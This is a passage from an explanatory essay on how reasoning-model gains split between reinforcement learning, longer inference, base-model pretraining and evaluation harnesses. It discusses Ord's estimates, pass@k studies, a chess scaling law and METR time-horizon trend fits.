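The gain from longer thinking took about 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than ten times as many on GPQA. Comparing the models at unequal token budgets would have distorted the split between training and thinking. On Mock AIME, 3.7's score rose by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling the tokens added about nine points. The shortest answers from 3.7 were about twice as long as 3.6's, so using them for the comparison would have put the gain from training at about 13 points instead of 4.

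For the same reason, Ord had to extend the trend line below the shortest answers to estimate the score at the old budget. He acknowledges that a straight line can't hold near 0 or 100 per cent, but says longer thinking still accounted for a much larger share with every S-shaped curve he considered. The bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only one pair of models from one company.

The split also depends on the order in which we make the two changes. We could instead give the old model the longer budget first and then replace it with the new one. If 3.6 gained nothing from 30 times the tokens, we would credit training with all 34 points on MATH. Training's share would probably be lower, since the old model could at least have sampled 30 answers and taken the most common, but nobody in this exchange measured this. Ord's percentages measure how much of the gain disappears if spending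 per question can't rise, but not how much would have happened without RL, which taught the model to use long chains of thought.

### How much reinforcement learning buys by itself

Ord extended the argument to later models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He used a later version of OpenAI's o1 charts whose axes show relative compute. A hundred times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66. That is 30 points per tenfold increase in inference and about 16 per tenfold increase in RL. Along the straight part of both curves, we can write roughly

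S = constant + 30 log₁₀ T + 15 log₁₀ R

Ten times the RL compute adds 15 points, the same gain as using √10 (about 3.2) times as many tokens at inference. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 at different token counts is consistent with this. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether there was one, so the GPT-5 comparison isn't an independent check.

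Comparing models at equal token counts helps test the one-time step hypothesis. Performance on this basis improved from o1 to o3 and again from o3 to GPT-5, so longer thinking can't explain the whole rise after the first reasoning model. But each new release also contained other improvements, which might include a better base model, and Ord points out that researchers can't control for them using public data.

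Ord's most pessimistic figure is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation, which took about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. The figure relies on two rough conversions. Two earlier studies, one about board games, equated a hundredfold increase in training compute with a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Ord then doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, to convert from inference to RL. He concluded that longer thinking was the main way left to turn compute into capability. That conclusion assumed that pretraining had stalled, but in 2026 the loss of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models fell faster than before.

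### Falling prices and rising bills

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, longer thinking often seems a more efficient use of compute than more RL. It also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful. Its first objection is that the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at five to ten times a year.

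The other objection is that the figure of 10,000 depends on slopes from a few points on one company's charts, and better RL methods can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently in 2024, when RL was a small part of its training costs.

The first objection doesn't contradict Ord's split, because he asked where a gain came from when a model was released, while Epoch AI asked how long the extra cost lasts. Needing fewer tokens for the same score is another way of describing a higher curve. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly for real work. The second objection weakens Ord's forecast more than his account of the past.

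*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured these trends with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Its figures are based on the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, so they include the cost of reasoning models' longer answers. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on Mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent interval of 0.7 to 32 is consistent with no fall. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the cost for open models fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

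Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even while the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores rose with the price held constant, which is an equal-budget comparison for the whole market. They fitted the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer against time, with and without price in the formula. Converted into yearly growth in the odds, their results for the best-value models are:

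| Benchmark | Price free to change | Price held constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.7 times | 2.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Mock AIME | 13.5 times | 9.0 times |

Holding price constant removes about half of the trend (in log-odds) on GPQA but leaves most of it on the other two benchmarks. This seems to conflict with Ord's finding that longer thinking produced 92 per cent of one model's gain on Mock AIME. Scores on Mock AIME were the most sensitive to price, but the adjustment there is small because the best-value models didn't get much more expensive over time. Ord, by contrast, compared two models whose answers differed greatly in length. There is some doubt about the GPQA result, because holding price constant made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set records on that benchmark.

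Benchmarks like these have fixed questions. When tasks get longer, as they do in METR's measurements of time horizons, token counts can rise simply because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that people also need more time for larger tasks, and proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. If a new model completes tasks twice as long for twice the money, that fraction stays the same, and the model is no closer to being too expensive to use. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data. The objection doesn't affect Ord's comparison of the two Claude models, because both answered the same questions.

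### Gains from the harness

The equal-budget comparison fails if the two models run in different harnesses. The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 provided an unusually clear example. That day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories.

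| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
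| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores differ by 37 points although the weights, the parameters fixed by training, are the same. Extra spending can't explain the difference, since the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $7,300 less than the one that scored 62.7 per cent. On the games it solved in both harnesses, the model used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter. The table also shows that a budget has to be measured rather than inferred from the effort setting, since Astra cost less at maximum effort than at any other setting in either harness.

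The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. In the same harness, the gain was 55 points, not 92, though that is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the consistent basis for comparing companies.

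The 37 points depend partly on training, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so they face unfamiliar conditions when a harness discards that reasoning. When the harness kept the reasoning and condensed histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. Either harness can suit a scaling study, provided that both models use the same one.

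### Paying once or at every use

A developer pays for training once, but pays for inference every time someone uses the model:

total cost = training cost + number of answers × cost per answer

Ord estimates that RL added only about 1 per cent to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Using 30 times as many tokens per answer makes each answer cost about 30 times as much. Companies already spend more on running models than on training them, so the higher cost per answer matters much more to them.

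Ord's exchange rate between RL and tokens shows when training more costs less than thinking longer. Suppose that pretraining costs one unit and a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.10 units, as he supposes for o1 and o3. The new model reaches the old score with a third of the tokens, which cuts the cost of running it by two-thirds. The extra 0.09 units of training therefore pay for themselves if running the old model would have cost more than 0.135 units, which is a small amount for a popular model. But if RL already costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase adds nine units, and running the old model would have to cost more than 13.5 units. That threshold is a hundred times higher, though heavy enough use would still exceed it.

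Early users pay most of the premium for long thinking because prices fall over time. In Epoch AI's example, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later if prices fell tenfold a year. A chip shortage could keep the newest models expensive for longer. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects that everyday users would then move to smaller models.

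The difference also matters for regulation. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the EU AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California's AI safety law also uses a compute threshold. A developer who lets an existing model reason for longer or gives it a better harness can make it considerably more capable without adding to its training compute.

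## Testing how far the second curve depends on the base model

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more RL and a better base model. The gains from the two add up if the RL curve doesn't depend on the base model. If it does, the same RL improves a weak base less, so cutting pretraining lowers the final score by more than it lowers the base model's own score.

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test how far the second curve depends on the base model. They have compared a base model with its own RL-trained version, looking for problems that only the trained one solves. They have also given the same RL training to several base models and compared the gains. Both kinds of experiment used models far smaller than the leading companies' own.

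### Reliability and reach

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model with p = 2 per cent has a pass@128 of about 92 per cent. If RL raises p to 60 per cent, a single attempt becomes thirty times as likely to be correct. But the base model already found a solution in most batches of 128 attempts, so RL may have made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve at all.

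Pass@1 can rise while the range of problems a model can solve shrinks. For example, if the base model solves each of ten problems 2 per cent of the time, and after RL the model always solves six of them and never the other four, pass@1 rises from 2 to 60 per cent. The trained model's pass@k stays at 60 per cent however large k gets, while the base model's keeps rising and overtakes it at 46 attempts.

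To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 correct answers out of 256, the estimate of pass@128 is 97 per cent. Pass@k therefore gives credit for a solution even if nobody could have picked it out from the wrong answers. That makes it a poor measure of usefulness, but a reasonable one of what a model can produce.

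### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to published RL-trained models and their base models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They also tested programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

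In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

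After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new problems, so the model was overfitting. That may explain part of the fall in pass@256 on new problems, but pass@256 also fell on the training problems.

The drop in pass@256 is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on this base model, three gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the new problems, and three gave a lower one. On MATH500, an easier set, all six gave a slightly higher one. The safer reading is that RL raised pass@1 a great deal and left pass@256 about the same, though pass@256 fell with longer training.

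The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of them. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability of the trained model's answers under the base model, which was about the same as that of the base model's own likelier answers. They checked this on only two problems.

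They conclude that the base model limits what RL can reach. Even if they are right, RL still has a lot of room to improve the model. After 450 steps, the model solved 28 per cent of the new problems on one attempt, while the base model solved 69 per cent within 256 attempts. RL could therefore more than double the single-attempt score without solving any problem that the base model can't solve within 256 attempts. A small effect on pass@256 doesn't imply that RL gives only a one-time gain.

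Another of their results shows that model size doesn't set the limit. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought beat the base model at every k, an improvement that RL on the model's own attempts hadn't produced.

### Where training does extend reach

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite, claiming that prolonged RL can uncover strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. If so, the shorter runs stopped too early. Longer training also needs more care. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose programming score dropped sharply when the researchers continued training without changes, and others that levelled off. Many RL methods penalise a model for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The researchers replaced that copy with a recent one and cleared the optimiser's memory of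 past updates, after which training could continue.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what data the base model was trained on. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of different animals in several zoos. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of the model with RL, each on 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

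On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern. On longer problems, RL consistently raised pass@128 if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what pretraining had covered. The largest gain was 42 per cent, and the gains extended to test problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains.

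The mechanics of RL make this plausible. GRPO, a common method, compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If all eight answers in a group fail, or all eight succeed, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. A problem with a 2 per cent success rate gives at least one success in 15 per cent of groups of eight. At a success rate of one in 10,000, that falls to about one group in 1,250. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it solves sometimes, which Zhang and colleagues call its edge of competence.

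That edge can move as the model improves, because some problems that were out of reach become trainable. They therefore suggest re-testing the pool of problems during training. Repeating this might extend what a model can solve a long way without changing the base model, and the separate curve depends on gains of that kind. But the experiment covers only one such extension, so it doesn't show when the process would stop.

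Zhang and colleagues found a stricter dependence on pretraining. They pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting and on a varying number of very short problems in another, then used RL equally on both settings. RL failed to carry the skill over to the second setting when it had made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At 1 per cent, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A difference that small would hardly change the average pretraining loss, so two base models with equal loss could respond very differently to the same RL. The formula S = h(R, T; L) is therefore too simple, because the content of the base model's pretraining data matters as well as its loss.

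Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in larger models. In mathematics, RL mostly raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. The effect also depended on the training data. On a set of programming contests, training Qwen on mathematics alone and training it on mathematics and code changed pass@k in opposite directions at large k.

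For each of 240 questions, they also compared the strategies in 16 answers from the base Qwen model with those in 16 answers from the trained one. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average against 3.24. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. In one programming question, for example, every base answer compared all pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a binary search.

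Those strategies need not be new to the model. A strategy that the base model chooses 2 per cent of the time has a 72 per cent chance of being absent from 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can raise or lower pass@k merely by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has. For example, if a base model succeeds once in 4,096 attempts, its pass@1024 is 22 per cent. If RL makes the model pick the same strategy more often, so that it succeeds once in 200 attempts, pass@1024 rises to 99 per cent. The increase looks like a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem.

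### What large k can and cannot show

More attempts also give a model more chances to be right for the wrong reason. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find a given answer within 1,024 tries 64 per cent of the time, and would "solve" about 19 of 30 problems. Yue and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per AIME problem, so guessing could undermine that part of their result.

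They checked in several ways whether lucky guesses explained the result. They removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, and the curves kept the same shape on the remaining 18. They then read the chains of thought behind the correct answers to the hardest of these problems. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. For the hardest problems in GSM8K, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. Both models therefore guessed occasionally, but the base model didn't do so noticeably more often. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the programming results, since it is hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

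Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which grading the reasoning as well as the answer changed how base and trained models compare. Zhang and colleagues also graded the reasoning, counting a solution only if every intermediate step was correct. Their finding that RL can extend a model's reach is therefore the least likely to rest on lucky guesses, although it comes from the smallest and most artificial models.

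These results may not carry over to the leading companies' models. The largest base model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and their own runs lasted a few hundred steps. They leave open whether a model trained with far more RL would eventually overtake its base model, and suggest that training with many rounds of feedback from an environment might make this possible. Coding agents now train in roughly that way. The experiments show that a higher pass@1 doesn't prove a model can solve problems its base model couldn't, but that RL can produce this ability under the right conditions. How often the companies meet those conditions is still unknown from this evidence.

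On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and reach becomes less clear. If a 200-step task fails at the first error and errors are independent, as in the formula pⁿ, a base model with 95 per cent accuracy per step finishes it about once in 28,500 attempts, and needs nearly 20,000 attempts for an even chance of a single success. If RL raises accuracy to 99.5 per cent per step, the model finishes 37 per cent of the time. RL has only made already common correct steps more common, but the model can now regularly complete a task that the base model would practically never finish. Results on short mathematics problems are therefore weak evidence of whether RL can keep extending the time horizon.

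### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

Comparing one base model with its trained version can't show how much a better base model would have gained. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen models learned faster from RL, but larger models also differ in pretraining loss. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both the amount of pretraining and the amount of RL, using chess to keep the compute manageable.

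The researchers pretrained ten sizes of model, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict moves in human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained no ordinary language, only games written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and each model was trained on up to 52 billion tokens. The researchers then trained the models on examples of reasoning, in which a list of possible continuations comes before the chosen move. For RL they used chess puzzles with a single correct solution. The model got a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The main analysis uses four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and covers 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, each with its own RL run.

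Most of the runs ended before the scores levelled off, so a log-sigmoid's ceiling would have been a guess. Shen and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to each run's pass@1 against the logarithm of RL compute, and then looked for properties of the base model that predicted the line. The result is

R = f(L) + g(N, D) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. C₀ is a reference amount of RL compute, set at 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term gives the score at C₀, and the function g gives how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

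For the first term they fitted

f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 L)

which gives these scores after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL:

| Pretraining loss | Predicted pass@1 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9% |
| 0.55 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.45 | 43% |
| 0.412 (the fitted floor) | 68% |

Equal reductions in loss bring larger and larger gains, much as Pachocki expects for language models. Differences between base models persisted after RL, and the rank correlation between loss and score rose in magnitude from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰.

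The second term matters more for telling the hypotheses apart, because a separate curve requires g to be the same for every base model, and it wasn't. The slope rose with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84 on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in tokens added a little under 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while model size added less.

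This is the most direct evidence that the second curve depends on the base model, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the slope also depends on which part of the curve they observed. A log-sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so a weak base model that is still at the bottom of its curve will have a low slope even if the whole curve has the same shape as a stronger model's. On easy puzzles, the best models came close to a perfect score and their slopes shrank.

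The choice of scale also matters. Suppose that RL doubles the odds of success on every base model. A model that starts at 10 per cent then reaches 18, and one that starts at 40 reaches 57. The better base gains 17 points instead of 8, so a curve that is independent of the base model in odds can look dependent on it in percentage points. The gain in points may be what matters for deciding how to spend a budget, but a larger gain isn't enough to show that RL works differently on a better base.

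The ceilings offer some further support, at least in the 20-million-parameter family, where the runs were long enough to estimate them. Across ten base models that differed in pretraining, the fitted ceiling ranged from 12 to 47 per cent, and a linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90 per cent of the variation. More RL would not have brought the worst of these models level with the best. All ten had the same number of parameters, so the result doesn't show how ceilings change with size.

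Chess also lets researchers examine new ability more closely than pass@k does. A position has a limited number of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of each one before and after RL. If RL only sharpened existing preferences, raising every probability to the same power and rescaling would reproduce its effect. In the 50-million-parameter model they examined, such sharpening accounted for 17 per cent of the change after 750 steps. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move. This mix of gains and errors helps explain why pass@16 barely moved in the larger models while pass@1 rose.

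### Splitting a budget

Shen and colleagues could predict the result of any split of compute between pretraining and RL by using the joint law with a Chinchilla-style formula for the loss. They estimate RL compute at ten operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes during training, compared with six in pretraining. The extra four come from generating the answer and scoring it with the frozen copy.

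They searched about 400 ways of splitting compute between pretraining and RL for each of 260 budgets and 13 model sizes. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20 per cent where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28 per cent where a 680-million-parameter model was best. The predicted score hardly changes near the optimum, so the rise in the share is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. At small budgets, starting RL earlier didn't make up for a weaker base model. For pass@16, more pretraining was often the better use of compute at any budget.

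DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining, far below these shares. But the optimum depends on the exponents for chess, where the loss falls much faster with additional data than it does for language, and on puzzles whose answers a program can check perfectly. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that the industry used too little compute for RL by a factor of five or more.

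To see whether the pattern holds for language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same training on worked solutions and the same RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. Because all 14 checkpoints came from one run of one model, loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't test the effect of model size.

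### Why the law fails at frontier budgets

The chess law predicts well within its range. When the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 1 percentage point if they knew the base model's loss and 2 if they had to predict that too. The error grew to nearly 5 points when they left out every 680-million-parameter run and predicted those from the smaller models, an extrapolation by a factor of 3.4 in model size.

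A frontier model would be over a thousand times larger still, with, say, 10¹² parameters, 2 × 10¹³ pretraining tokens and 10²⁶ FLOP of RL. Its loss would be close to the floor, so the first term gives about 0.68. Its RL compute is six tenfold steps above the reference. In the fits that left out a model size, the smallest effect of data on the slope is 0.016 for each tenfold increase in tokens. The frontier model has four tenfold increases over a run on 2 billion tokens, which add 0.064 to the slope. Even if RL had done nothing for the smaller run, six steps at a slope of 0.064 would add 0.38. The predicted pass rate is then 106 per cent, before counting any effect of model size.

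The impossible result arises because the straight line has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues warn against taking the line as evidence of unlimited improvement and keep their budget calculations within the range they observed. Forecasting results at larger budgets would require knowing how the ceiling depends on the base model, and the ten small chess models provide little evidence about that.

### Evidence from larger models

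*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses existing models instead of new training runs to estimate what score a developer could reach after post-training, given the compute used for pretraining. For each benchmark, the researchers estimate the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores at each level of pretraining compute, and describe this boundary with an S-shaped curve. Using a high percentile filters out models with poor post-training, which would lower an average.

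The boundary was more predictable than the base models' scores. On models not used in the fit, its calibration error was 2.2 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for a boundary that ignored compute. In mathematics, the boundary kept improving over time, so developers were getting better reasoning from the same pretraining compute. A fixed relation between that compute and the score cannot explain this improvement.

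This is consistent with a second curve but doesn't isolate one, because better pretraining data, RL and longer answers could all have moved the boundary. The boundary also follows the best results at each level, so it can move when more developers try, even if no single method improves.

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tests the role of data in a controlled experiment. The researchers pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens and varied the stage at which the models received reasoning examples of the kind developers normally save for post-training. Shen and colleagues count this work as evidence that pretraining and post-training are coupled. It also blurs the line between the two stages, because moving worked solutions into pretraining makes the base model a better starting point for RL. Whether that counts as progress in pretraining or in reasoning methods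 is partly a matter of definition.

### Latent ability and gains at constant loss

Pachocki regards RL as a way to draw out abilities that the model already has from pretraining. In Kaplan's comparisons, scores rose while the loss stayed the same, with o3 scoring 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The two claims are compatible because they describe different quantities. A base model can have an ability that is almost useless because it appears in only one attempt out of fifty. Making that ability reliable raises scores a lot without changing the loss. The results of Yue and colleagues fit this pattern, since pass@1 nearly tripled on new problems while pass@256 fell slightly.

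They do conflict over credit, since Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's progress to pretraining. On a dependent curve, that question may have no single answer. Take these invented scores:

| | Little RL | Much RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 20 | 35 |
| Better base | 30 | 60 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right gains 40 points. A company that increases RL first will credit RL with 15 of those points and the better base with 25, while one that improves the base first will credit the base with 10 and RL with 30, and both will have measured correctly. OpenAI's history fits this pattern if Pachocki is right that chain of thought became productive with GPT-4.

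Researchers disagree about what happens if a company keeps the same base model and continues to increase RL, and this is the disagreement that matters for the future. If RL only draws out abilities the base model already has, gains on a given kind of task should shrink as pass@1 approaches the base model's pass@k at large k. If RL can extend the range of problems the model is able to solve, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the base model's initial pass@k is not a limit. Kaplan's description of loss as a lower bound on capability, not an upper one, is consistent with this second possibility. His comparisons don't establish it, because either process could produce a gain of 22 points.

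## Reading two curves out of a record kept by date

Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading companies' models, and the companies rarely publish how much compute they used for pretraining or RL. Outsiders do know each model's release date and test scores, so several groups have looked for a second curve in charts of capability against time.

The fullest attempt is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, February 2026). Ge and colleagues dispute METR's finding, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They argue that base models were levelling off, that reasoning had kept the total rising, and that reasoning could soon level off too.

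### One exponential or two logistic curves

METR estimates a model's time horizon, h, from its results on a set of software tasks, using the formula

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When t equals h, p is one half. METR fits a straight line to ln h against release date, so h grows exponentially.

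Ge and colleagues replace the straight line with

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where d is the release date, b is the ability of the base model and r is the added ability from reasoning, which counts as zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. In the main version, b and r are both logistic curves. Each grows fastest at its inflection point, where it stands at half its ceiling. Because the formula multiplies the two abilities, the same improvement in reasoning adds more minutes on a better base. That makes it a form of the dependent curve, with time in place of compute.

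They fitted the formula to the 15 models METR had classed as the best of their time. The horizons below come from Epoch AI's published copy of METR's original measurements.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | No | 0.04 |
| davinci-002 | May 2020 | No | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | March 2022 | No | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5.4 |
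| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | No | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | No | 30 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 56 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Yes | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 137 |
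| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Yes | 162 |

The fitted base curve has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, and the fitted reasoning curve has its at 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues also fitted a single logistic curve to all 15 horizons. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint, so according to that curve growth had already begun to slow.

### What the errors measure

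They compared the curves by their mean squared error. The square root, in the last column, gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 |
| Two logistic curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The logistic curves fit best, but errors measured in minutes depend almost entirely on the latest models. Missing GPT-4's horizon by a factor of two is an error of about 5 minutes, no larger than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by 3 per cent. A logistic with the same inflection date, fitted to the horizons above, has nearly the same error as Ge and colleagues found, but it gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute instead of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of about two seconds. This curve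 would do much worse if errors were measured on logarithms, which treat a factor of two the same at any length.

The last row of the table, the formula with two exponentials, has a different problem. If γ₂ is close to zero, this formula turns into METR's single exponential, so its best possible error can't be much larger than METR's. The error in the table is eight times as large because the curves were fitted to different objectives. Ge and colleagues chose the formula's constants to match success and failure on individual tasks, METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons, and the single logistic was fitted to minimise the error in minutes.

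Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their formulas have more constants than METR's and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to. They call the multiplication of the two abilities plausible but unproven. They say they aimed to show that a plateau fits the record about as well as an exponential, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible too. The later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past.

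### How little the record says about the base curve

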